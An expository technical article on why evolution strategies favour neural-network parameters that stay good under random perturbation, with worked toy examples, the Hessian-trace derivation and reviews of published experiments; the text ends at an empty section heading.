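# How evolution strategies favour solutions that survive changes to their parameters

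## Evolution strategies and the landscape they search

Evolution strategies (ES) are methods for improving a list of numbers by trial and error. To train a neural network, ES makes many copies of it, adds a little random noise to the parameters of each copy, scores the copies on a task and shifts the original towards the copies that did well. Students in Berlin invented ES in the 1960s to improve the shapes of objects tested in a wind tunnel. Since 2025, researchers have used it on large language models as an alternative to the reinforcement learning that usually finishes their training.

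An ES update depends only on the scores of the noisy copies, so ES makes progress only when the copies score better as a group. It gives no credit to a network that performs well but fails when its parameters change slightly. ES should therefore favour networks that keep performing well when their parameters change. Those networks might also differ from others in how they handle unfamiliar situations or in how stable their learned goals are.

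### Height over a space of parameters

A network's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually changes these numbers and nothing else. If a network had only two parameters, every possible version of it would be a point on a sheet of paper, with the first parameter as the distance across and the second as the distance up. A network with a million parameters is a point in a space of a million dimensions, where distance and direction mean the same as they do on paper.

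Each point also has a height. In ordinary training the height is the loss, a number that grows as the network's mistakes get worse. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, describe the loss landscape as the way the training objective changes with the parameters. In reinforcement learning the height is the reward, so better solutions are higher in the reward landscape, the reverse of a loss landscape.

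Take a toy network with parameters a and b and the loss

L(a, b) = 2a² + ½b²

This is a valley with its lowest point at a = 0, b = 0. At a = 1, b = 2, the network's loss is 2 + 2 = 4.

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Here the slopes are 4a and b, so at (1, 2) the gradient is (4, 2). It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and the opposite direction lowers the loss fastest.

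Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. In the toy network, moving one unit along a adds 4 to the slope in that direction, and moving one unit along b adds 1. The Hessian is the table of all such rates, with one row and one column per parameter. Here its top row is 4, 0 and its bottom row is 0, 1. The zeros mean that moving along b does not change the slope along a, and vice versa; a term such as ab in the loss would make them nonzero. The Hessian trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, which is 5.

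Slope and curvature together predict what a small step does. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, gives the general rule for a step d from a point w, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

At the bottom of the valley, the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term remains. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 along a but by only 0.005 along b, so the toy solution is sharper along a.

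A real network's Hessian is far too large to write down, but researchers know roughly what its eigenvalues look like. These are the curvatures along the landscape's principal axes, which are perpendicular but need not line up with individual parameters, and they too add up to the trace. Grosse says that during training there are usually some large positive eigenvalues, some small positive or negative ones, and a great many zeros. The zeros arise because the network has more parameters than it needs, so some directions in parameter space do not affect the loss. A good solution therefore usually has many neighbours that do equally well.

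"Sharp" and "flat" are ambiguous because people measure them differently. Kalra and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the single sharpest direction. The trace adds up the curvatures in all directions. Suppose one network has a single curvature of 100 and 999,999 zeros, and another has a million curvatures of 0.01 each. The first is ten thousand times as sharp as the second by the largest eigenvalue, but the second is a hundred times as sharp as the first by the trace. The trace is the natural measure for ES because random noise perturbs the parameters in every direction at once, at least while the noise is small. With larger noise, curvature at a point can be misleading, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) adds measures that evaluate the loss at perturbed points some distance away.

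### One update, with numbers

An ES update begins with N noise vectors, each holding one random number from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution for every parameter. N is the population size. ES multiplies each vector by the noise scale σ, adds it to the parameters and scores the resulting copy. It then normalises the scores and moves the parameters by the score-weighted sum of the noise:

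θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ zᵢεᵢ

Here θ stands for the parameters, εᵢ for the noise in copy i and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The z-score zᵢ is the reward of copy i minus the mean reward of the population, divided by the standard deviation. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use this form for language models. The standard version also divides by σ, a constant that they fold into α.

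We return to the toy network at (1, 2), using the negative of the loss as its reward, and set σ to 0.1 and N to 4.

| Copy | Noise ε | Perturbed parameters | Reward | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1, +1) | (1.1, 2.1) | −4.625 | −1.34 |
| 2 | (−1, +1) | (0.9, 2.1) | −3.825 | +0.45 |
| 3 | (+1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | −4.225 | −0.45 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (0.9, 1.9) | −3.425 | +1.34 |

The mean reward is −4.025 and the standard deviation is 0.447. The noise vectors, each multiplied by its z-score, sum to (−3.58, −1.79), and dividing by four gives (−0.894, −0.447). The learning rate is 0.05, half of σ, the same ratio as in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares ES with reinforcement learning. The update moves the network to about (0.955, 1.978), and its loss falls from 4 to 3.78.

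The step goes twice as far along a as along b, which is exactly the downhill direction, (−4, −2), found without computing a slope. The match is exact only because these four noise vectors are so regular. Four real Gaussian draws would be less regular and would give only a rough direction, sometimes a bad one. Using more copies averages out the error. But the update is always a weighted sum of the noise vectors, so 30 copies of a billion-parameter network can move it in at most 30 independent directions per step, out of a billion.

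Copy 1 did worst, but it affects the step as much as copy 4 does, because its negative score pushes the network away from its noise. The normalisation also removes the scale of the reward, so multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the step. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) replaced the rewards with ranks so that one copy with an unusually high reward could not dominate. They also paired every noise vector with its negative, as the table does with copies 1 and 4 and copies 2 and 3, which makes the estimate less noisy.

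The copies' mean reward is slightly below the undisturbed network's −4 because the reward landscape is curved. ES is designed to increase this average over the cloud, called the smoothed objective, rather than the undisturbed network's own reward.

### Differentiating the loss, or varying the actions

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates the slope directly. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to calculate the slopes for all parameters together, using only a few times as much computation as running the network once. SGD calculates these slopes on a small batch of training examples, takes a step downhill and repeats with the next batch. With the exact gradient and the same learning rate of 0.05, the toy network would go from (1, 2) to (0.8, 1.9), and its loss would drop to 3.09.

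ES is inefficient when a usable derivative exists. In preliminary experiments reported in OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), estimating the gradient with ES on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, can be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. A backward pass computes a derivative for every parameter, while ES gets only a single score from each noisy copy.

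Often the reward has no usable derivative. Suppose a language model always picks the most likely next word, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. A small enough change to the parameters leaves the answer and the reward the same. A larger change alters one word, which may change the whole answer. The landscape therefore consists of plateaus and cliffs, and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

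Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, avoid this problem by making the actions random. The network (the "policy") outputs a probability for each possible action, and the training program samples from those probabilities. For a language model, an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Backpropagation then differentiates the probabilities, not the reward, to find the parameter change that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method of this kind, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of the group.

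ES puts the randomness into the parameters. Salimans and colleagues set the two methods side by side as two ways of smoothing the same jagged problem:

- Policy gradient: average of reward × ∇ log p(actions)
- ES: average of reward × ε / σ

∇ log p(actions) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the actions the network took. The second formula replaces it with the noise vector, so no differentiation is needed. Each copy can then act deterministically. Qiu and colleagues make their language models pick the most likely token every time, so every difference in score between copies comes from their parameters.

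This changes how a reward is credited to its cause. When a policy takes a thousand random actions and receives one reward at the end, any of those actions could have caused it. Salimans and colleagues calculate that the variance of a simple policy gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for ES does not depend on that number. Practical policy gradient methods can reduce the variance, for example by giving less weight to distant rewards, but this can bias the estimate.

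Evolution strategies can learn from parameter noise only if some perturbed copies of the network do better than others. OpenAI noted that in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent taking random actions occasionally reaches the key on the first level, while one with a randomly perturbed network very rarely does.

### From a wind tunnel to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel were students at the Technical University of Berlin when the method began. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, date the decisive experiment, on a jointed plate in turbulent air, to June 1964. The method changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new shape unless it was worse. On a noisy physical apparatus, this beat the textbook strategies, including one that followed gradients. The method later produced a hot-water nozzle so strange that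 it took a while to understand why it worked.

Evolution strategies adopted Gaussian noise after Schwefel found in 1965 that the search could get stuck when changes were discrete and large ones were too improbable. In his 1971 dissertation, Rechenberg analysed the Gaussian version on two simple model functions and found that progress per step is inversely proportional to the number of variables. If the same scaling held when training a model with billions of variables, each step would make very little progress.

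These early strategies kept the best candidates and discarded the rest. In *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2008), Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues regarded this as a waste of information and used every score, including the bad ones, to estimate a gradient. Their method improves a probability distribution from which it draws candidates, and the full version adapts the distribution's width as well as its centre. A longer 2011 paper with the same title, also by Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, shows that the distribution has to narrow around an optimum to locate it precisely.

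Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI kept the width of the noise distribution fixed and scaled up the rest of the method. Their workers shared random seeds, so each could reconstruct the others' noise and only had to send a single score. With 1,440 workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari games, one hour of ES used about as much computation as a day of A3C, a policy gradient method of the time, and performed better on 23 games and worse on 28. The results were respectable, but interest stayed modest as networks grew, and searching the full parameter space of a large language model looked hopeless.

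In 2025, Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to train models of up to eight billion parameters with a population of only 30 copies. Earlier studies had used 10,000 copies or more for networks a thousand times smaller. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, built each noise matrix from two thin ones, which reduced the compute needed to run each copy so much that populations could exceed a million. By August 2026, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, were training models of up to 32 billion parameters with ES and comparing them with models trained with policy gradients.

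### Why the choice of method might matter

Many settings of the parameters can get the same score on a task, so the reward doesn't determine which one a developer ends up with. That depends on the starting point, luck and the training method. The choice between these methods therefore affects more than how much computation training takes.

Salimans and colleagues saw a hint of this in their walking robots. Some ES runs produced humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, gaits that never appeared with TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization, another policy gradient method) on the same robot and task. But this difference is about exploration, and we can learn little from it about how well either kind of walker tolerates changes to its parameters.

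Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, gave a more specific reason to expect a difference. Ordinary gradient methods improve a single point, while ES improves a cloud of fixed size around a point, so they can end up in different places even when both succeed. They left the implications open.

Much of the difficulty of AI safety comes from differences between networks with equal scores. Developers check a model's behaviour on certain tasks, with the parameters it has at the time. They then fine-tune it, compress it to save memory and release it to users whose requests nobody anticipated. Two models that looked identical in training can behave differently at any of these stages. A preference for robust parameters might help at some of them, or it might protect only against random noise in the parameters.

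## What evolution strategies optimize

Let f(θ) be the reward of a network with parameters θ. The smoothed objective is the average reward of the noisy copies over all possible draws of the Gaussian noise ε:

J(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ]

E is the average, which is estimated from a population of N copies. J equals f when σ is zero. When σ is larger, J is a blurred version of the reward landscape, in which the height at each point is a weighted average of the heights around it.

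Smoothing the reward removes its jumps. Suppose a network has one parameter, and its reward is 0 when the parameter is negative and 1 when it is positive. The slope of f is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The smoothed reward is the share of copies whose parameter is positive. With σ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1, that share is 16%, and it rises steadily as θ increases, so ES has a slope to follow. As Sarkar and colleagues note, the derivatives of J exist even when f is discontinuous. ES can therefore train a language model on answers scored only as right or wrong.

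### A gradient from scores alone

ES needs the slope of J without the slope of f. The trick is to write the same average another way. Let z = θ + σε be the parameters of one copy, and let p(z) be the Gaussian density centred on θ, which tells us how often ES draws z. Then

J(θ) = ∫ f(z) p(z) dz

Each candidate network z has a fixed reward. Moving θ changes only how often ES draws that candidate, so θ appears in p and nowhere else, and we only have to differentiate p:

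∇J = ∫ f(z) ∇p(z) dz

The slope of any positive function equals the function times the slope of its logarithm. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is −|z − θ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its slope with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which is ε/σ. Substituting this gives

∇J = (1/σ) · E[ f(θ + σε) · ε ]

This step is called the likelihood-ratio trick, and Wierstra and colleagues used it to derive their method. The right-hand side is an average of reward times noise. The update in the worked example estimated this average from four copies, using normalised rewards.

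Because the noise averages to zero, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected value of the estimate, but it can make the estimate far more accurate. If all the rewards lie between 1,000 and 1,001, most of the raw sum is 1,000 times whatever the sampled noise vectors happen to add up to.

*Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of dealing with this. One subtracts the reward of the undisturbed network, and the other pairs each noise vector with its negative. With the same number of evaluations, subtraction is more accurate on a straight slope. But pairing is more accurate at the bottom of a symmetrical bowl, where the paired scores cancel and give the correct answer, zero, while subtraction gives a nonzero estimate.

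Gao and Sener (2022) point out in *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* that both estimators are unbiased for the slope of the smoothed objective J but biased for the slope of the original objective f. A larger population reduces the random error but not this bias, so even with infinitely many copies, ES would climb J rather than f.

### How curvature enters

The rule for small steps shows how J differs from f. For a step of σε,

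f(θ + σε) ≈ f(θ) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. Now average each term over the noise. The first term is constant. The second averages to zero, because every ε is as likely as its negative. The third is a sum of products Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ. When i and j differ, the two noise values are independent and their product averages to zero. When i and j are the same, the average of εᵢ² is 1. Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives, and the diagonal adds up to the trace:

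J(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

The third-order terms also cancel by symmetry, so for a smooth function the error is of order σ⁴. In the toy network, the Hessian of the loss has a trace of 5, so the Hessian of the reward has a trace of −5. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives an extra term of −0.025, which is exactly the difference between the copies' mean reward of −4.025 and the undisturbed network's reward of −4.

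The sign of the term depends on whether we measure loss or reward. At the bottom of a loss valley the curvatures are positive or zero, so the term raises the smoothed loss, more so in a sharper valley. At the top of a reward peak they are negative or zero, so the term lowers the smoothed reward. Either way, if two solutions perform equally well when undisturbed, the flatter one has the better average. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same expansion for language-model agents in *Agentic ESOpt* and describe the trace term as regularization, a built-in penalty on some solutions.

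The toy network has the same curvature everywhere, so the trace term is constant and ES settles in the same place as gradient descent. The trace term affects where ES settles only if the trace varies. The trace can also be a misleading measure of flatness away from a peak or valley floor, where curvatures of +100 in one direction and −100 in another add up to zero even though neither direction is flat.

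The expansion also requires the whole noise vector to be short. Its length is about σ times the square root of the number of parameters, so with a billion parameters and σ = 0.001 it is about 32. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) warns that in high-dimensional, nonconvex problems, the terms the expansion leaves out can be large enough to undermine the preference for a small trace. ES still climbs the average in that case, but the trace no longer describes the average well.

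### Two peaks

With larger noise, we have to calculate the average itself. Suppose there is one parameter and the reward has two Gaussian peaks, one with height 1 and width 0.1 and the other with height 0.8 and width 1. An ordinary optimizer that searched the whole landscape would choose the higher peak.

Smoothing a Gaussian peak with Gaussian noise gives another Gaussian peak. The area under it stays the same, and its width grows from w to √(w² + σ²). A peak that gets wider without gaining area must get lower, so a peak of height A falls to

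A · w / √(w² + σ²)

| Noise scale σ | Narrow peak after smoothing | Broad peak after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.894 | 0.799 |
| 0.076 | 0.796 | 0.798 |
| 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.796 |
| 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.566 |

The broad peak has the greater smoothed height once σ exceeds about 0.076, slightly less than the width of the narrow peak. The trace formula gives a roughly correct crossover of 0.063, but at σ = 0.3 it gives the narrow peak a smoothed height of −3.5, which is impossible because the reward is never negative.

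The effect grows with the number of parameters. If the peaks had these widths in each of 100 directions, smoothing would multiply each peak's height by w/√(w² + σ²) 100 times, and the broad peak would be the higher one after smoothing from a σ of about 0.007. A real network is sharp in far fewer directions than it has parameters, so the noise it can tolerate depends on the number of sharp directions.

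The table compares the heights of the peaks, but ES only climbs from where it starts. If the peaks are three units apart and σ is 0.1, the narrow peak is lower than the broad one but still separate, so a run that starts on it will normally stay there. With σ = 1, the narrow peak is only a shoulder on the side of the broad one, and ES climbs past it. ES can reliably leave the narrow peak only if the noise is large enough to merge the two.

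Solutions can also lie along a continuous valley. Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026), in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers*, illustrate this with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimizers:

F(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)²

The Rosenbrock function, used as a loss, has its minimum at (1, 1), in a curved valley that is much flatter near the origin. Smoothing the function with Gaussian noise of scale σ moves the minimum to x = 1/(1 + 400σ²), y = x² + σ², and it shifts towards the origin as σ grows. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed minimum is at (0.2, 0.05). Points sampled around it have an average loss of 1.83, compared with 5.04 for points sampled around (1, 1). But the loss without noise is 0.65 at (0.2, 0.05) and zero at (1, 1), so ES gives up some performance at the centre to get a better average.

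### A proof for convex losses

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the trace formula to prove a theorem about where training ends up. Zeroth-order methods use a function's values but not its derivatives. The one they studied is ES with a single pair of copies per step. Each step scores the network at θ + σε and θ − σε, divides the difference by 2σ, and moves θ along ε in proportion to the result.

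Zhang and colleagues define a flat minimum as the solution with the smallest Hessian trace among all those that reach the lowest possible loss. Earlier researchers treated the trace term, (σ²/2) times the trace, as an error and chose σ small enough to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues treat it as part of what the method minimises, and prove that the method gets close to the minimum of the loss plus this term.

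The theorem requires a convex loss, one that never rises above the straight line between two points on its surface. The loss must also be smooth, with limits on how fast its first, second and third derivatives can change. Let d be the number of parameters and τ the permitted error in the trace. With σ of order √τ/d^1.5, the method needs on the order of d⁴/τ² steps to bring the expected trace within τ of the smallest possible value. The expected loss is then within a constant times τ/d² of its minimum.

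The number of steps is large because σ can't be too small or too large. After T steps, the error in the trace is at most d/(σ²T) + σ²d³, up to constants. A small σ gives only a weak push towards flatness, so training takes longer, while a large σ makes the higher-order terms matter. For a billion parameters, d⁴ is 10³⁶, far more steps than anyone could run. This is a worst-case upper bound, so real training may need far fewer steps, but we can't work out how many from the theorem.

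The bigger restriction is that the theorem assumes a convex loss. The minima of a convex loss form one connected region, so the theorem describes movement along a set of equally good solutions. It does not cover a choice between separate minima, and neural networks have nonconvex losses. Zhang and colleagues note that the analysis also works inside a neighbourhood where the loss is convex, but they leave the general nonconvex case open.

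Their clearest example lies outside the theorem, and they analyse it separately. Two lists of numbers, y and z, have to multiply to 1, and the loss is

(y·z − 1)² / 2

If each list has only one number, then y = 1, z = 1 and y = 10, z = 0.1 are both perfect solutions. Adding 0.1 to z raises the loss to 0.005 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The Hessian trace is |y|² + |z|², which is 2 for the first, balanced solution and about 100 for the second.

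Averaged over the noise, and per unit of learning rate, the method changes y by −(y·z − 1)z − σ²y and z by −(y·z − 1)y − σ²z. The first term in each expression is ordinary gradient descent. The second comes from the noise and shrinks both lists in proportion to their size, so the larger one loses more. Engineers often add similar shrinkage to training deliberately, as weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues measure the imbalance as B = (|y|² − |z|²)/2. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent leaves B unchanged, while under the noisy method the expected value of B decays at the rate 2σ². They ran 100,000 steps with σ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, which should reduce B to about 14% of its starting value. In their plots, the trace fell steadily under the noisy method and hardly moved under gradient descent or with vanishing noise. Larger noise reduced the trace more but left a larger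 error in the loss. The balanced solution that minimises the smoothed loss has a product of 1 − σ², or 0.99 in this run, instead of 1.

They then tested linear classifiers, for which the loss is convex. They used a random matrix to expand each example in two standard datasets from 123 and 300 features to 10,000, so that many different classifiers would fit the data. Support vector machines and logistic regression, two common kinds of linear classifier, gave the same pattern. ES was slower than gradient descent but reached similar training loss and test accuracy. The trace fell consistently under ES, and its solutions were flatter.

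The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, to classify short texts by sentiment or topic. The trace fell under both ES and gradient descent, but in most cases gradient descent ended with a smaller trace, lower training loss and higher test accuracy. They suspect that gradient descent's large learning rate also favours flat solutions. The experiment is consistent with the theory, but it does not show that ES finds flatter language models than gradient descent does. They also estimated the trace with noise 10 to 20 times smaller than the training noise, so they measured the curvature close to the solution rather than the average over the training cloud.

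### Noise that shrinks

The trace term is proportional to σ², so halving σ reduces it to a quarter. As σ approaches zero, the preference disappears and ES follows the ordinary gradient of f, if it exists.

Some practitioners reduce σ on purpose. Zheng and colleagues start with a large σ to explore, then lower it on a smooth schedule. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time. On puzzles with 15 blank cells, the model solved 53.1% when σ fell to a value above zero, 42.7% when σ stayed fixed and 28.1% when σ fell to zero. They attribute the last result to overfitting, which we would expect if nonzero noise keeps the model in a flatter region.

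Another possible explanation is that their models choose words partly at random, so two identical copies can get different scores. When σ is nearly zero, the copies are almost identical, and most of the difference between their scores is luck. Normalisation enlarges those differences to the usual size, so the update moves the parameters more or less at random. The test set also had only 32 puzzles. The experiment shows that the final noise scale matters, but not how much of the effect comes from flatness.

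Other methods let the algorithm choose σ. At the top of a reward peak, the smoothed height A · w/√(w² + σ²) is greatest when σ is zero. The algorithm can therefore raise its average reward by reducing σ while staying on a sharp peak, whereas with fixed σ it would have to move somewhere flatter. Gao and Sener observe that if the sampling distribution can shrink to a single point, maximising the average of f over it is equivalent to maximising f itself.

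Lehman and colleagues therefore attribute the pressure for robustness to the fixed noise scale. They imagine two routes to equally high rewards, one of which needs precise parameter values. ES with large fixed noise can only follow the other route, while the full version of natural evolution strategies could narrow its search distribution and follow either.

In Wierstra and colleagues' early experiments, the noise often shrank too fast, sometimes towards zero, and the search stopped before reaching a good solution. Partly to prevent this, they replaced the raw rewards with a function of the rewards' ranks that favoured good copies more strongly than it penalised bad ones.

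An algorithm can also adjust the noise separately in each direction. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) presents this as a natural extension of Gaussian smoothing, in which the search adapts the covariance (the shape and orientation of the cloud) along with its centre. The cloud can then become thin across a narrow ridge and stay long along it, so sharp directions lower its average score only slightly. But a full covariance has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion parameters. At that size, fixed noise of equal width in all directions is the practical choice, and it also preserves the preference for solutions that survive changes to their parameters.

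### Ranks instead of rewards

The way ES turns rewards into weights can change what it optimizes. The z-scores in the worked example mostly affect the length of the step. Ranks discard the sizes of the rewards, so any change that keeps their order, such as cubing them, leaves the update the same. A common formula, which Ackermann and Peluchetti give, sets a copy's weight to its rank divided by N, minus 0.5.

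ES with ranks therefore no longer maximises the plain average of f. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) describes such methods as replacing f at every step with a measure of how good each value is compared with the rest of the current cloud, so the standard of comparison changes as the cloud moves.

Akimoto and Ollivier (2012), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, studied algorithms that give equal weight to the best fraction of the copies and ignore the rest. For a broad family of these algorithms, and with a large enough population, they proved that each step instead improves a quantile, the score that this fraction of copies reaches. The average improves when the weights are proportional to the rewards.

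Three invented clouds show what difference this makes:

| Cloud | Average score | Score the best quarter reach | Chance of beating a copy from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every copy scores 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| B: 30% score 1, the rest 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| C: 95% score 1, the rest −100 | −4.05 | 1 | 95% |

A has the highest plain average. An algorithm that keeps the best quarter favours B or C over A, even though most copies in B fail. Salimans and colleagues ranked the whole population, which values each copy by how many others it beats. This puts A ahead of B but behind C, because a disastrous score counts no more than any other last place. ES with ranks still favours regions where most copies do well, but how badly the others fail makes no difference.

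Ackermann and Peluchetti also examined a method that weights each copy by the exponential of its negative loss, so that the best copies dominate. With a fixed exponential scale, the point it favours on the Rosenbrock function stays close to the sharp minimum at (1, 1) even when the noise is large. They then trained networks of about a thousand parameters to control a simulated two-link pendulum, scaling the exponent by the spread of the scores. When they added Gaussian noise to the finished networks, those from the exponential method lost more performance than those from ES, and mixtures of the two methods fell in between. All the methods searched with Gaussian clouds, so a network's robustness depends on how the algorithm combines the scores as well as on noise during training.

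### The centre of the cloud

Training maximises the average score of the cloud of perturbed copies, but developers deploy the network at its centre. The update can be computed without scoring that network. When the network is large, almost all the copies lie at a distance of about σ√d from the centre, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of parameters, so the cloud resembles a thin shell.

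The centre usually has a higher reward than the average over its perturbed copies. At a smooth peak with fairly small noise, the advantage is about σ²/2 times the size of the Hessian's trace, and for a convex loss the centre is never worse than the average. Neither result applies to every landscape. In a ring-shaped landscape that Lehman and colleagues built, the average reward is highest when the centre is in the hole, where the reward itself is lowest.

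Choromanski and colleagues note that the highest smoothed reward can't exceed the highest true reward, since an average is never greater than the maximum. But the parameters that maximise one aren't guaranteed to be close to those that maximise the other. *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026), which uses ES to plan under uncertainty, gives mathematical guarantees for the smoothed objective and measures the unsmoothed cost of the final decision in its experiments. Developers can likewise measure a trained network's unsmoothed reward by scoring the centre separately, which takes one more evaluation.

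A high average reward limits how many of the perturbed copies can score badly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the copies average 0.95, at most 10% of them can score below 0.5. This limit applies only to random noise of the size used in training. A change of the same length in a deliberately chosen direction could still ruin the network, because one bad direction among a billion has almost no effect on the average.

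## Experiments on toy landscapes and a simulated walking robot

To test whether ES prefers robust parameters, Lehman and colleagues designed five reward landscapes with only two parameters each, so that they could watch ES move across them. They also examined networks that ES and two other methods had trained to make a simulated humanoid walk. In the landscapes, wide noise sometimes led ES to the highest reward and sometimes kept it away. The ES walkers kept much more of their reward than the others did when random noise was added to their parameters, but later experiments on other tasks showed that this advantage can almost disappear.

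### Five landscapes

In each landscape, Lehman and colleagues compared ES with finite differences, a method that moves one parameter at a time by a tiny amount in both directions and calculates the slope from the change in reward.

In the ring-shaped Donut landscape, the reward is zero in the hole, but the average reward across the ES cloud can be highest when the cloud is centred there. With σ = 0.16, ES centred its cloud in the hole. If the hole had a radius of 0.05, for example, only 5% of the copies would fall inside it at this σ, compared with 54% at σ = 0.04. With σ = 0.04, ES moved the centre out of the hole, and with σ = 0.002 it settled at the edge, as finite differences did.

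The Narrowing Path is a ridge that gets higher but thinner from left to right. Finite differences followed it to the end. ES stopped early with σ = 0.12 and got further with smaller values of σ. To see why, suppose copies that miss the ridge score nothing. Where the ridge extends one σ to either side of the centre, 68% of the copies stay on it. Where it extends half as far, only 38% do, and the reward on the ridge would have to rise by almost 80% to make up for the loss.

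On Fleeting Peaks the reward also rises to the right, but a row of small peaks interrupts the climb. ES with σ = 0.16 passed over them and reached the highest region, because such small peaks hardly affect the average reward. With σ = 0.048 it jumped from one peak to the next and got stuck on the last. With σ = 0.002 it never left the first peak, and finite differences got stuck in the same way.

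In the Gradient Gap, a strip of zero reward cuts across a smooth slope. Finite differences stopped at the strip, and so did ES with small noise. With σ = 0.18, some copies landed on the far side, and their higher rewards moved the centre across. The Gradient Cliff is a control with no higher reward beyond the edge, and ES with wide noise stayed on the high ground. Lehman and colleagues also gave finite differences momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. With enough momentum, finite differences crossed the gap but also ran off the cliff.

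Wide noise helps on Fleeting Peaks and the Gradient Gap but hurts on the Narrowing Path and the Donut. It helps on the first two because the copies reach further, which is useful even when the final solution doesn't need to be robust. On the Narrowing Path, staying robust means giving up the reward further along the ridge. Lehman and colleagues left open which of these landscapes real tasks most resemble.

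An intermediate σ can also work best. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, built a two-parameter landscape for two alternating tasks, with one peak that suits both and many local optima around it. With σ = 0.4, ES found the shared peak and stayed there. With less noise it stopped at a local optimum, and with σ = 0.8 it ended on the shared peak in only 4 of 24 runs, because averaging over such widely spread samples blurred that peak into its neighbours.

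Two-dimensional landscapes can be misleading, however. In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the copies form a thin shell only when there are many parameters. With the walking robot's 167,000 parameters and σ = 0.02, the shell has a radius of about 8.17. They proved that with many parameters and enough copies, ES moves in the same direction as a finite-difference method that takes random steps as long as the shell's radius.

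This is partly a disagreement about names, since Lehman and colleagues reserve "finite differences" for tiny steps. A method that takes steps as large as those of ES would also favour robust parameters. But Raisbeck and colleagues also suspected that ES works in practice because σ is small enough for it to follow the ordinary gradient. If so, the preference for robust parameters would hardly matter. The proof doesn't establish whether this is true, because what counts as small depends on the task.

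### Thirty walkers

The simulated humanoid is rewarded for walking fast without wasting energy. Its controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 parameters. Lehman and colleagues trained it with ES, with the policy gradient method TRPO and with a genetic algorithm. Like ES, the genetic algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the parameters, but it keeps only the best copies as parents, so a parent's lineage can continue even if only a few of its offspring perform well.

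The researchers took ten independently trained networks from each method, all with a reward of about 6,000, which they treated as competent walking. The simulation is random, so they ran each network 1,000 times to measure its normal reward. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and ran each copy 100 times. The robustness score is the median reward of the copies divided by the original network's normal reward.

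With noise of 0.02, the ES networks scored significantly higher than those from either other method (p < 0.01 on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of the scores). The genetic algorithm needed much smaller noise in training, 0.00224, because larger mutations too rarely left a working network. Even with this smaller noise, its networks scored lower than the ES networks with noise about nine times as large.

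Perturbing parameters during training is therefore not enough to make a network robust. ES selects for parameters whose perturbed copies do well on average, while the genetic algorithm can succeed with a few lucky copies. The result also suggests that noise of 0.02 is not small on this task, at least around the solutions the other methods find.

But TRPO's networks were also significantly more robust than those of the genetic algorithm, at both noise levels. TRPO was trained without parameter noise, so something else must have made its networks robust, perhaps its random actions or its gradient updates. Lehman and colleagues left the question to future work, so we can't tell how much of the ES networks' robustness came from the smoothed objective and how much from whatever helped TRPO.

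### Other explanations for the difference

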